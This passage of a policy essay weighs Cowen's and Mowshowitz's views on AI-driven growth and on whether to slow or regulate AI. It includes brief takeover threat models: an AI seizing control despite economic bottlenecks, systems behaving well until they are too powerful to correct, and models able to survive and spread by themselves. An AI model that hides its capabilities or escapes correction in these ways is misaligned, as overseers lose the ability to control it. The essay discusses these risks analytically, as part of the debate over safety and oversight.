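Cowen also points out that people with higher IQs earn only modestly more, which he takes as a sign that more intelligence would not raise productivity dramatically. But wages leave out what other people gain from a worker's output. When Patel asked in the third interview, Cowen guessed that innovators keep 2% to 5% of the benefits they bring to society. If so, wages miss most of the value of intelligence in innovation, where it matters most for growth. The wage data also cover only human levels of intelligence.

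### AI as extra people, and China as a precedent

Patel then set AI aside and asked what would happen to growth if the world's labour force doubled tomorrow. Cowen was not sure the difference would be noticeable.

Many growth economists would disagree. In Jones's models, people produce ideas, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it, so more researchers make the whole world richer. AI could make this process self-reinforcing. Adding ordinary machines brings diminishing returns because the number of people who can operate them is limited. A machine that can also do the operator's job removes that limit, and the extra output can pay for more machines. Mowshowitz likewise argued for treating AI as additional population.

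Cowen thinks Jones's model relies too heavily on one factor. He said Renaissance Florence had about 60,000 people, and its art came from many things going right at the top, not from the size of its population. Patel asked whether a world with a tenth as many people could have today's economy and technology. Cowen said no, but explained that a shrinking population can destroy an economy even though a growing one does not enlarge it in proportion. His explanation addresses a population that falls to a tenth of its size, while Patel had asked about one that was always that small. If the smaller world could not have reached today's economy and technology, population size matters more than Cowen allows.

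Florence is also an awkward example for Cowen, since software makes it possible to copy the best workers. In *AI #102*, his weekly post of early February 2025, Mowshowitz discussed an essay by Patel on companies staffed entirely by AI workers of roughly human ability. Such a company could copy its best employee, or a whole team that works well together, along with their unwritten know-how. Mowshowitz doubted Patel's assumption that the copies would all serve the company's interests, but he thought the gains would be very large even if AI never passed human level. Cowen had linked to the essay approvingly, and Mowshowitz asked, "What's our new RGDP growth estimate, I wonder?" (RGDP is real GDP.)

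Energy is the bottleneck Mowshowitz took most seriously. Cowen said new nuclear plants may take ten years or more and would supply only a tiny part of the energy Patel's vision needs. Mowshowitz found this plausible but said it "implies rather a lot of growth". AI would strain a whole country's energy supply only once people were using it on an enormous scale.

China is a precedent for fast, lasting growth. Mowshowitz puts its growth at about 9% a year since 1978, and Patel asked where the bottlenecks were in China's case. Cowen answered that China started from an income of around $200 a head and remains a middle-income country. His reply is partly convincing, because China could copy machines and methods that already existed elsewhere. Mowshowitz had suggested in 2024 that growth from AI might also be a kind of catching up, with AI unlocking a higher level of technology for the rest of the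 economy to adjust to. But somebody would still have to discover that technology first. China still counts against one part of Cowen's case, since it shows that slow institutions need not stop rapid growth when a government badly wants it.

Cowen also appealed to markets. If investors expected to be much richer soon, they would have less reason to save, and real interest rates would rise. In 2024 he called interest rates and share prices "startlingly normal". Mowshowitz, who has worked as a trader, does not believe that markets are reliably efficient. Interest rates are also hard to use as evidence in the dispute over risk, because people who expected extinction would see little point in saving either. Normal rates suggest that investors expect neither rapid growth nor extinction, though they might be wrong about both.

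### Half a percentage point

Cowen guesses that AI will raise annual growth by half a percentage point. An economy that grows at 2.5% instead of 2% is about 16% larger after 30 years. Cowen told Patel that the extra growth would "transform the entire world", though people would hardly notice it in any single year.

A gain of 16% is worth trillions of dollars, but an economy growing at 2% adds that much in about seven and a half years. People in the mid-2050s would have the incomes they would otherwise have had in the early 2060s. It is hard to call that a transformed world unless GDP leaves out most of what changes. Cowen suggested in the third interview that GDP stops being a good measure when living standards change enough, but in that case his half point is a poor guide to how much AI will change the world.

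Mowshowitz argued that Cowen's own expectations imply faster growth than Cowen predicts, provided that people let AI proceed at all. The example of loaves and haircuts provides a check. If AI leaves half the economy untouched, the other half must become 38% more productive over 30 years for total output to rise by 16%. That is a remarkably small effect for what Cowen called the smartest "knowledge entity" humanity had created. Fixed proportions are also the assumption most favourable to Cowen, because they stop people from switching to whatever gets cheaper. If the AI-using half became ten times as productive over 30 years, growth would rise by about two points a year, even if the other half did not improve.

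Cowen could defend his number by saying that AI will not reach all of the faster half, either. Much of it is physical work such as building, driving and cooking. If AI affects only a quarter of the economy, productivity there has to rise to about 2.2 times its original level to produce the same 16%, which sounds more like his description of AI.

Cowen's remark that a drug might take 10 years instead of 20 can also be read in two ways. If every innovation arrives ten years early but researchers start no more projects than before, the economy gains ten years of progress once. Spread over 40 years, that adds half a percentage point to annual growth, which is exactly his estimate. But if researchers who finish in half the time go on to start twice as many projects, innovation permanently runs twice as fast, and growth could eventually rise by as much as two points. Cowen's argument depends on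 the first reading, which he supports by citing approvals and clinical trials.

Cowen's simpler argument for caution is that American growth has rarely strayed far from 2% a year, despite railways, electricity and computers. He admits that he cannot explain this. Patel answered by imagining a farmer in 2000 BC, who could have cited a much longer record of almost no growth against anyone predicting the Industrial Revolution. Cowen replied that he and the farmer would have agreed that it would take a long time.

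### What kind of AI are they talking about?

Mowshowitz assumed that the whole fourth interview was about a world without superintelligence. He thought a forecast of half a percentage point was possible only on that assumption, and he still considered Cowen's views on the value of intelligence well outside reasonable bounds.

Cowen rejects this reading. He ends his February post by saying that none of his views depend on pessimism about AI models, and that his opinion of the technology is roughly the average of what he hears from people who build it. In April 2025 he went further and said OpenAI's new model, o3, was AGI. TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen AGI is already here by the original definition* (2025), which summarises a talk-show interview from July, reports that he still expected a slow take-off, partly because most jobs involve the physical world and useful robots were still far off.

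If AGI means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, then o3 was not AGI. Patel explained why in a June 2025 essay that Cowen excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh on slow AI take-off* (2025). He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast and rated them 5 out of 10 at short, self-contained writing tasks. Unlike a human assistant, they did not improve with experience. Patel had come to expect slower progress because the models were not yet good enough, which differs from Cowen's reason.

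The o3 claim helps show where Cowen and Mowshowitz disagree. If AGI had already arrived in April 2025 and the economy carried on as before, then AGI of that kind has little economic effect, but we can't infer from this what systems that can do a whole job without supervision would do. In Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025), Cowen says that the stronger AI becomes, "the more the weaknesses of the other factors bind you". When Joel Hellermark of the software company Sana later asked him whether he was assuming a human bottleneck in every sector, Cowen said, "That's right." He expected call centres to become much more fully automated within ten years, but thought they were too small a part of the economy to matter much and that progress would come slowly, sector by sector.

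### The record so far

Cowen's forecasts of AI ability have been too cautious. In the fourth interview he said he would not be shocked if a model regularly beat human experts on economics questions in less than three years. A few months later, in a post Mowshowitz reprinted in *AI #102*, he wrote that OpenAI's o1 pro would beat him and all his readers in an economics test. His growth forecast hardly changed, however. In January 2026 he still expected half a point, though he now called a full point possible, according to TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen AI won't move the GDP needle as fast as hoped* (2026). In May, Fortune reported that he predicted AI would change most jobs without causing mass unemployment.

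Cowen wrote in February 2025 that he had so far seen no evidence against his broad expectation for growth. Such evidence would be hard to find this early. If the extra half percentage point of annual growth he expected had started in January 2025, it would have added only about 1% to GDP by the end of 2026, and ordinary booms, recessions and statistical revisions can move growth by more than that.

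Jones also expects the effect to stay modest for a decade or two, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). This is awkward for Mowshowitz's side because Jones's work is a main source for the idea that more researchers, human or artificial, lead to more growth.

Early growth figures can't show whether Mowshowitz is right about AI that no longer needs people, because a slow start fits both his view and Cowen's. Mowshowitz also takes frictions seriously. In *On not feeling the AGI* he discussed a model by the research group Epoch AI that predicted roughly 30% additional growth a year, and complained that it left out the regulatory, legal and social obstacles that would matter most if there were no take-off.

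Both men expected opposition from workers to be a larger obstacle. Cowen told Patel that there would be a massive fight once AI visibly changed the world. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #102* that he had expected far more resistance from doctors and lawyers than he had seen, and that programmers, the first profession to adopt AI widely, had put up almost none.

### Would the same bottlenecks slow a takeover?

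Some of Cowen's bottlenecks restrain only those who follow the rules. The FDA can delay the sale of a new drug for years, and a faculty senate can hold up a new curriculum, but neither can stop an AI from designing a pathogen, stealing money or breaking into computers. An economy could therefore grow at 2.5% a year and still contain an AI capable of seizing control.

Physical bottlenecks are more reassuring. An AI that got rid of humanity while robots were still clumsy would have nobody to run its power stations or make its chips. Until robots can do that work, even a very intelligent system has a strong reason to keep people around. Cowen's doubts about robots and energy therefore count against a sudden takeover as well as sudden growth.

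Cowen's arguments for slow growth count for less against a gradual loss of human control. His forecast assumes that people stay involved, but if they are the weakest link in every process, as his O-ring argument has it, a company gains most by removing them. The more they slow growth, the stronger that incentive becomes. Mowshowitz expects competition to push companies to remove people until AI systems run the best firms and humans no longer make any decisions that matter.

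## Should governments slow or regulate AI?

If competition pushes companies to remove people from decisions, a government could in principle restrain all the companies at once. Cowen thinks the American government should not try. Most of his reasons would apply even if AI were quite dangerous.

### Cowen's case for going ahead

In a March 2023 post, Cowen assumed that AI was coming whatever Americans decided. He thought somebody would lead, and he preferred the United States to China. Waiting, he argued, would only produce a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. He saw no hope of an international agreement when governments could not revive the World Trade Organization, make the United Nations work or stop the war in Ukraine.

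Cowen also thinks that AI becomes safer through use. He argues this most fully in a May 2024 Bloomberg column, which The Irish Times also ran as *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (2024). He writes that nobody solved, or could have solved, the safety problems of the printing press or the computer in advance. People dealt with them case by case, and the inventions were a boon even though some of those efforts failed. He wants companies to build AI systems, offer them to users and improve them along the way.

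Many technologies did become safer this way. Airliners are safe largely because investigators learned from crashes. But the method works only if people notice the failures and survive them. Mowshowitz is happy to rely on it for systems like GPT-4. He expects today's safety methods to stop working just when a system becomes capable enough to be dangerous, and nobody can repair an AI that has already taken control. In *AI #15*, his weekly post of early June 2023, he acknowledged that he might be wrong about this. Cowen's method has a good chance of working if dangerous systems first fail in small, visible ways, but almost no chance if they behave well until they are too powerful to correct.

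### The race with China

Mowshowitz accepted part of the inevitability argument. In March 2023 he had no hope of preventing GPT-5 and knew of nobody who had any. But that doesn't mean nobody can slow later systems, and he pointed out that companies and governments were already slowing AI over more ordinary safety concerns.

Mowshowitz answered the China argument with an example in which the probability that everyone dies is 50% if America quickly builds AGI first and 75% if China does. He stressed that he did not endorse these numbers. On these assumptions, America should race because doing so cuts the risk by a third, but racing would still be the most dangerous thing anyone had ever done. He complained that Cowen treated an argument for the lesser evil as a reason to be cheerful.

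The example also leaves out a third possibility, which is to slow down and use the time. Suppose careful work would reduce the risk to 20% if America stayed ahead, and let p be the probability that a slowdown lets China overtake. Slowing is then safer than racing when

75p + 20(1 − p) < 50,

which holds if p is below about 55%. If the careful work only reduces the risk to 40%, p has to be below about 29%. The argument for racing therefore depends on how likely China is to overtake and on how much safety the extra time would buy. Cowen's post gives no estimate of either. The original 50% isn't fixed either. Mowshowitz argued that treating a race as inevitable makes it faster and less safe.

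Mowshowitz doubted that China could make real progress in AI except by imitation. Chinese companies have done better than that suggests. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model roughly as good as OpenAI's o1, only a few months after OpenAI first showed o1. Still, Chinese companies have mostly followed American ones. If they depend on having someone to follow, an American slowdown would slow them too, though it would also let them close the gap.

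Cowen has been mostly right so far about international agreement. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which acknowledged that the most capable AI systems could do catastrophic harm but did not commit either country to any limits on AI.

### A crash programme for alignment

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a young researcher who had debated Cowen at an Emergent Ventures conference, thought both sides were missing a better option. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, he compared them to the two loud camps during Covid, one that wanted permanent lockdown and one that wanted to let the virus spread. In his view, the productive answer was to develop vaccines as fast as possible and wear masks in the meantime.

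He proposed an AI version of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid vaccines into production. The best machine-learning researchers would work on alignment in billion-dollar projects, privately funded if government was too slow. Meanwhile, AI companies would let independent auditors examine each powerful model. A company could go ahead if the auditors found no catastrophic risk. If a model could, for example, build bioweapons or survive and spread by itself, the company would not release it until it passed safety checks.

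Aschenbrenner agreed with Cowen that America must beat China, and he opposed the six-month pause that many AI researchers had called for in March 2023. He argued that developers would spend the pause preparing a bigger training run, so it would delay progress by much less than six months. He also doubted that a halt could last. The arms treaties of the 1980s left both superpowers with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. Powerful AI models, by contrast, become easier to build every year, and a single cheat could overtake everyone who had stopped. He was open to a later pause if auditors found an imminent danger.

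He put the chance of existential catastrophe at only about 5% over 20 years, so his plan doesn't require Mowshowitz's pessimism, but it does assume that funding can solve alignment quickly. Vaccine developers in 2020 knew what they were trying to make and could use clinical trials to check whether it worked, while alignment researchers had no agreed test for whether a system smarter than themselves was safe.

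According to Aschenbrenner, Cowen complained that Mowshowitz and Alexander had failed to address China or reason historically. The first charge is unfair to Mowshowitz, who did address China. But he gave little reason to think a deal was possible, beyond saying that nobody would get one by assuming it was hopeless.

### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023, hundreds of experts signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

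Cowen argued in *What the AI ‘extinction’ warning gets wrong* that the warning would backfire. In his view, the more people talk about extinction, the more AI becomes a matter for the national security establishment, whose priority is to defeat foreign adversaries. He thought security officials doubt that anyone would police an agreement with China or Russia, and that if they hear AI could be immensely powerful, they will insist that America have the most powerful AI.

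His other objections were also political. Voters would ask why executives who feared extinction didn't stop. The signatories came mainly from the West Coast, Toronto and Britain, and a congressional aide would wonder why community bankers and car dealers hadn't signed. The signatories also recommended nothing, whereas scientists who saw an asteroid coming would have specific ideas about deflecting it. He added in Marginal Revolution's *Where the AI extinction warning goes wrong* (2023) that none of these objections depended on how large the risk was.

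Mowshowitz called these arguments "bizarre" in *AI #15*. He asked whether it could really be bad for safety that the leading companies had admitted to an extinction risk, and whether the organisers should have looked for car dealers in Republican districts. He thought the sentence had already been useful, because people could no longer claim that only those who had never built AI worried about extinction.

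His questions don't really answer Cowen, who was asking whether the statement would lead to better policy. The early evidence on this was mixed. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded by considering a global AI watchdog in London and went to Washington to propose an international summit. The Center for AI Safety followed the statement with three proposals, on legal liability, regulatory scrutiny and human oversight, so the complaint about missing recommendations soon no longer applied. But Mowshowitz himself noticed that the proposals mostly targeted everyday harms and left out the measures most likely to prevent extinction.

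### The Dial of Progress

Mowshowitz suspected that Cowen's arguments had an unstated purpose. Later in June 2023 he published a theory about this, the Dial of Progress, and applied it to Cowen and to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had just written his own defence of AI.

According to the theory, both men believe that society in effect has one dial, which sets how freely people may build anything, whether houses, power plants or AI. They think it would be best to turn the dial up and make a narrow exception for technologies that could kill everyone. But they believe public debate can't handle exceptions, so any talk of extinction turns the whole dial down. They expect the resulting rules to protect established companies and restrict harmless uses of AI without preventing the disaster. Someone who believes this should cheer for progress in public and leave careful safety work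 to insiders working quietly.

Mowshowitz's main parallel was Covid, where one camp always wanted more restrictions and the other always wanted fewer. He thought the sensible approach would have been to weigh each measure's drawbacks against its effect on infections. He admitted that the parallel was imperfect, because people eventually learned that being outdoors was safer than being indoors, that cleaning surfaces mattered little and that singing together was risky. He thought they learned this only because some people kept insisting on the details.

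Mowshowitz partly accepts the idea of a single dial that turns progress up or down across all fields. He would turn it up as far as realistically possible, even though this might speed up dangerous AI, because he thinks people in a richer and more hopeful society would be more willing to take care. He also suggested that Cowen and Andreessen cling to AI because they are losing the fight for progress everywhere else. If people were free to build in other fields, fewer would see AI as the last hope for progress.

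He then offered several trades:

- The two sides could discuss honestly, and in private if necessary, how far the one-dial theory is true.
- People worried about extinction could concentrate on targeted private efforts, and in return the advocates of progress could support them quietly with companies and officials.
- The worried side could ask for heavy spending on safety instead of a slowdown. He cited Hinton's suggestion of a dollar on safety for every dollar spent on making AI more capable.
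- They could also campaign harder for housing, energy and immigration, while Cowen and Andreessen put more of their effort into those subjects and stopped publicly dismissing the risk.

The theory is a weak account of what Cowen was doing. It explains why he might make a bad argument but doesn't show that the argument is bad. His warning about the national security establishment could be correct whatever his motives were. The theory is also hard to refute, because every unconvincing column counts as evidence for a hidden strategy. A simpler explanation is that Cowen means what he writes. *Stubborn Attachments* made much the same case well before this debate.

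Cowen's response to Covid also doesn't fit well with the theory that he thinks the public can only choose between more and less. Aschenbrenner points out that Cowen rejected both permanent lockdown and letting the virus spread, and that he helped fund research through a programme called Fast Grants.

Mowshowitz called his model incomplete, and it is more useful as a claim about politics than as an account of Cowen's thinking. It predicts that worry about extinction will lead to rules about issues other than extinction, and a Senate report soon provided a test of this.

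### The month the movement "died"

Cowen opened his May 2024 column by declaring that the month would be remembered as the one in which "the AI safety movement died". He thought the movement had peaked with the call for a pause in March 2023. His main evidence was a report by a bipartisan group of senators, led by then majority leader Chuck Schumer, that called for large federal spending on AI research and stressed the American lead over China. He also cited rising share prices, fierce competition between AI companies, and the lack of papers in *Science* or *Nature* with models predicting the end of the world.

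Some of Cowen's evidence was thin. Share prices, like the interest rates he had cited earlier, reflect at most what investors expect. That same month, *Science* published an article by Bengio, Hinton and others warning that people could irreversibly lose control of AI, although it was a policy article with no formal model. Cowen's best evidence was the political fact that no government had come close to adopting a pause.

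In his Marginal Revolution post *The death of the AI safety movement?*, Cowen made the narrower claim that safety work would continue under many names, but "AI safetyism" had peaked as an intellectual movement. He noted that he had drafted his column before the latest controversies at OpenAI, where the leaders of the team working on controlling superhuman AI had just resigned.

Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #65* that, given the resignations, rarely had anyone picked a worse moment to try to establish such a claim. He reported that Cowen had told him he was not taking any of it back. The resignations arguably supported both men, because they made AI safety front-page news but also showed safety researchers losing an argument inside the most prominent AI company.

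Mowshowitz wanted to read the Senate report before responding properly. In *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)* he went through it item by item. The senators wanted at least $32 billion a year for AI, and he agreed with Cowen that support for research and American competitiveness ran all through the report. But he also found most of the policies that people worried about extinction had been asking for:

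- The senators encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and not to release those that fell short of industry standards. They also asked committees to work out when the law should require testing before release.
- They wanted rules based on what a system can do, with substitutes such as computing power where tests are unreliable.
- They asked when, or whether, the government should restrict exports of powerful AI systems, and whether security mechanisms built into advanced chips were feasible.
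- They raised the possibility of classifying sufficiently powerful systems, as the government does with nuclear weapons data. Mowshowitz could not remember having considered this before.
- They called for a better definition of AGI and estimates of its likelihood and risks.

The words "existential" and "catastrophic" each appear once in the report, both in the appendix, and "extinction" does not appear at all. Mowshowitz found this worrying but still considered the report closer to a win than a loss.

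Mowshowitz reads the details better than Cowen does, but he gives them a lot of weight. The report is largely a list of requests from one committee for other committees to explore or consider things, and Congress had passed no law requiring tests of the most advanced models when its session ended in January 2025. The report also partly supports Cowen's 2023 warning, because its questions about AGI, export controls and chips all appear in the national security section.

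The Dial of Progress also fits the senators' report fairly well. Alongside measures against catastrophe, the senators proposed consulting workers about AI, protecting children, policing discrimination and possibly banning some uses. Mowshowitz feared that the consultations could grow into something like America's environmental reviews, which now delay construction for years. He told libertarians to worry far more about these ideas than about rules for the largest models. But the report contained both kinds of proposal, which a strict one-dial theory would not predict.

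### California's bill

Cowen called state legislation the biggest obstacle to AI development. His example was California's SB 1047, which aimed to prevent catastrophes caused by the largest models. He said it would require "pre-approval for advanced systems". In his reading of the Senate report, Mowshowitz instead described the bill as requiring developers to evaluate their own systems.

Mowshowitz's description of the bill is more accurate. Developers would have had to test for dangerous abilities, adopt safety plans and answer to the state for what they certified, but they would not have needed an agency's permission to release a model. This difference matters for Cowen's argument because his standard example of a harmful bottleneck is a regulator who has to approve every drug. Cowen could still say that legal liability might make companies nearly as cautious as an approval requirement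 would. Mowshowitz thought the bill's size threshold was about right and that exempting models above it would clearly be a mistake.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that makes the biggest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

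### Had the movement peaked?

For about a year, events seemed to support Cowen's claim. The veto came four months after his column. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 promising fewer restrictions on AI, and that June his administration removed "safety" from the name of the government's AI Safety Institute.

Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. In July 2025 the Senate removed the ban from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1, which showed how few senators wanted to defend it in public. The AI safety movement shared this victory with many opponents of the ban who cared about children, musicians' rights or the powers of the states, and had no particular view on whether AI could cause human extinction. That December, however, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

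Surveys by the Pew Research Center have found that far more Americans are mainly concerned about AI than mainly excited by it, but their concern can be about jobs, electricity bills or their children's schoolwork. Most of the anger at AI comes from outside the AI safety movement. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a violent attack that members of the public hostile to AI celebrated, while people in the movement condemned it.

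Some states have nevertheless moved towards what the movement asked for. In December 2025 New York followed California with the RAISE Act. Both states' laws require the developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and both are aimed at catastrophic risks, as SB 1047 was. Cowen had warned about state bills in the same column in which he declared the movement dead. He may still be right if he meant only that the writers and philosophers who first raised the alarm had lost influence, but then we could infer little from their decline about what governments will do.

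Neither law stops anyone from building more powerful systems. Cowen still doubts that anything could, and he and Mowshowitz remain far apart on this. In *Pick Your Poison*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Mowshowitz discussed why modest prudence may not be enough and why developers need to pace their most advanced work. He also weighed the danger of a single dominant AI power against the danger of many competing ones. Cowen's preference for American leadership does not resolve this dilemma, because a lead large enough to end the race would also give whoever held it enormous power over everyone else.
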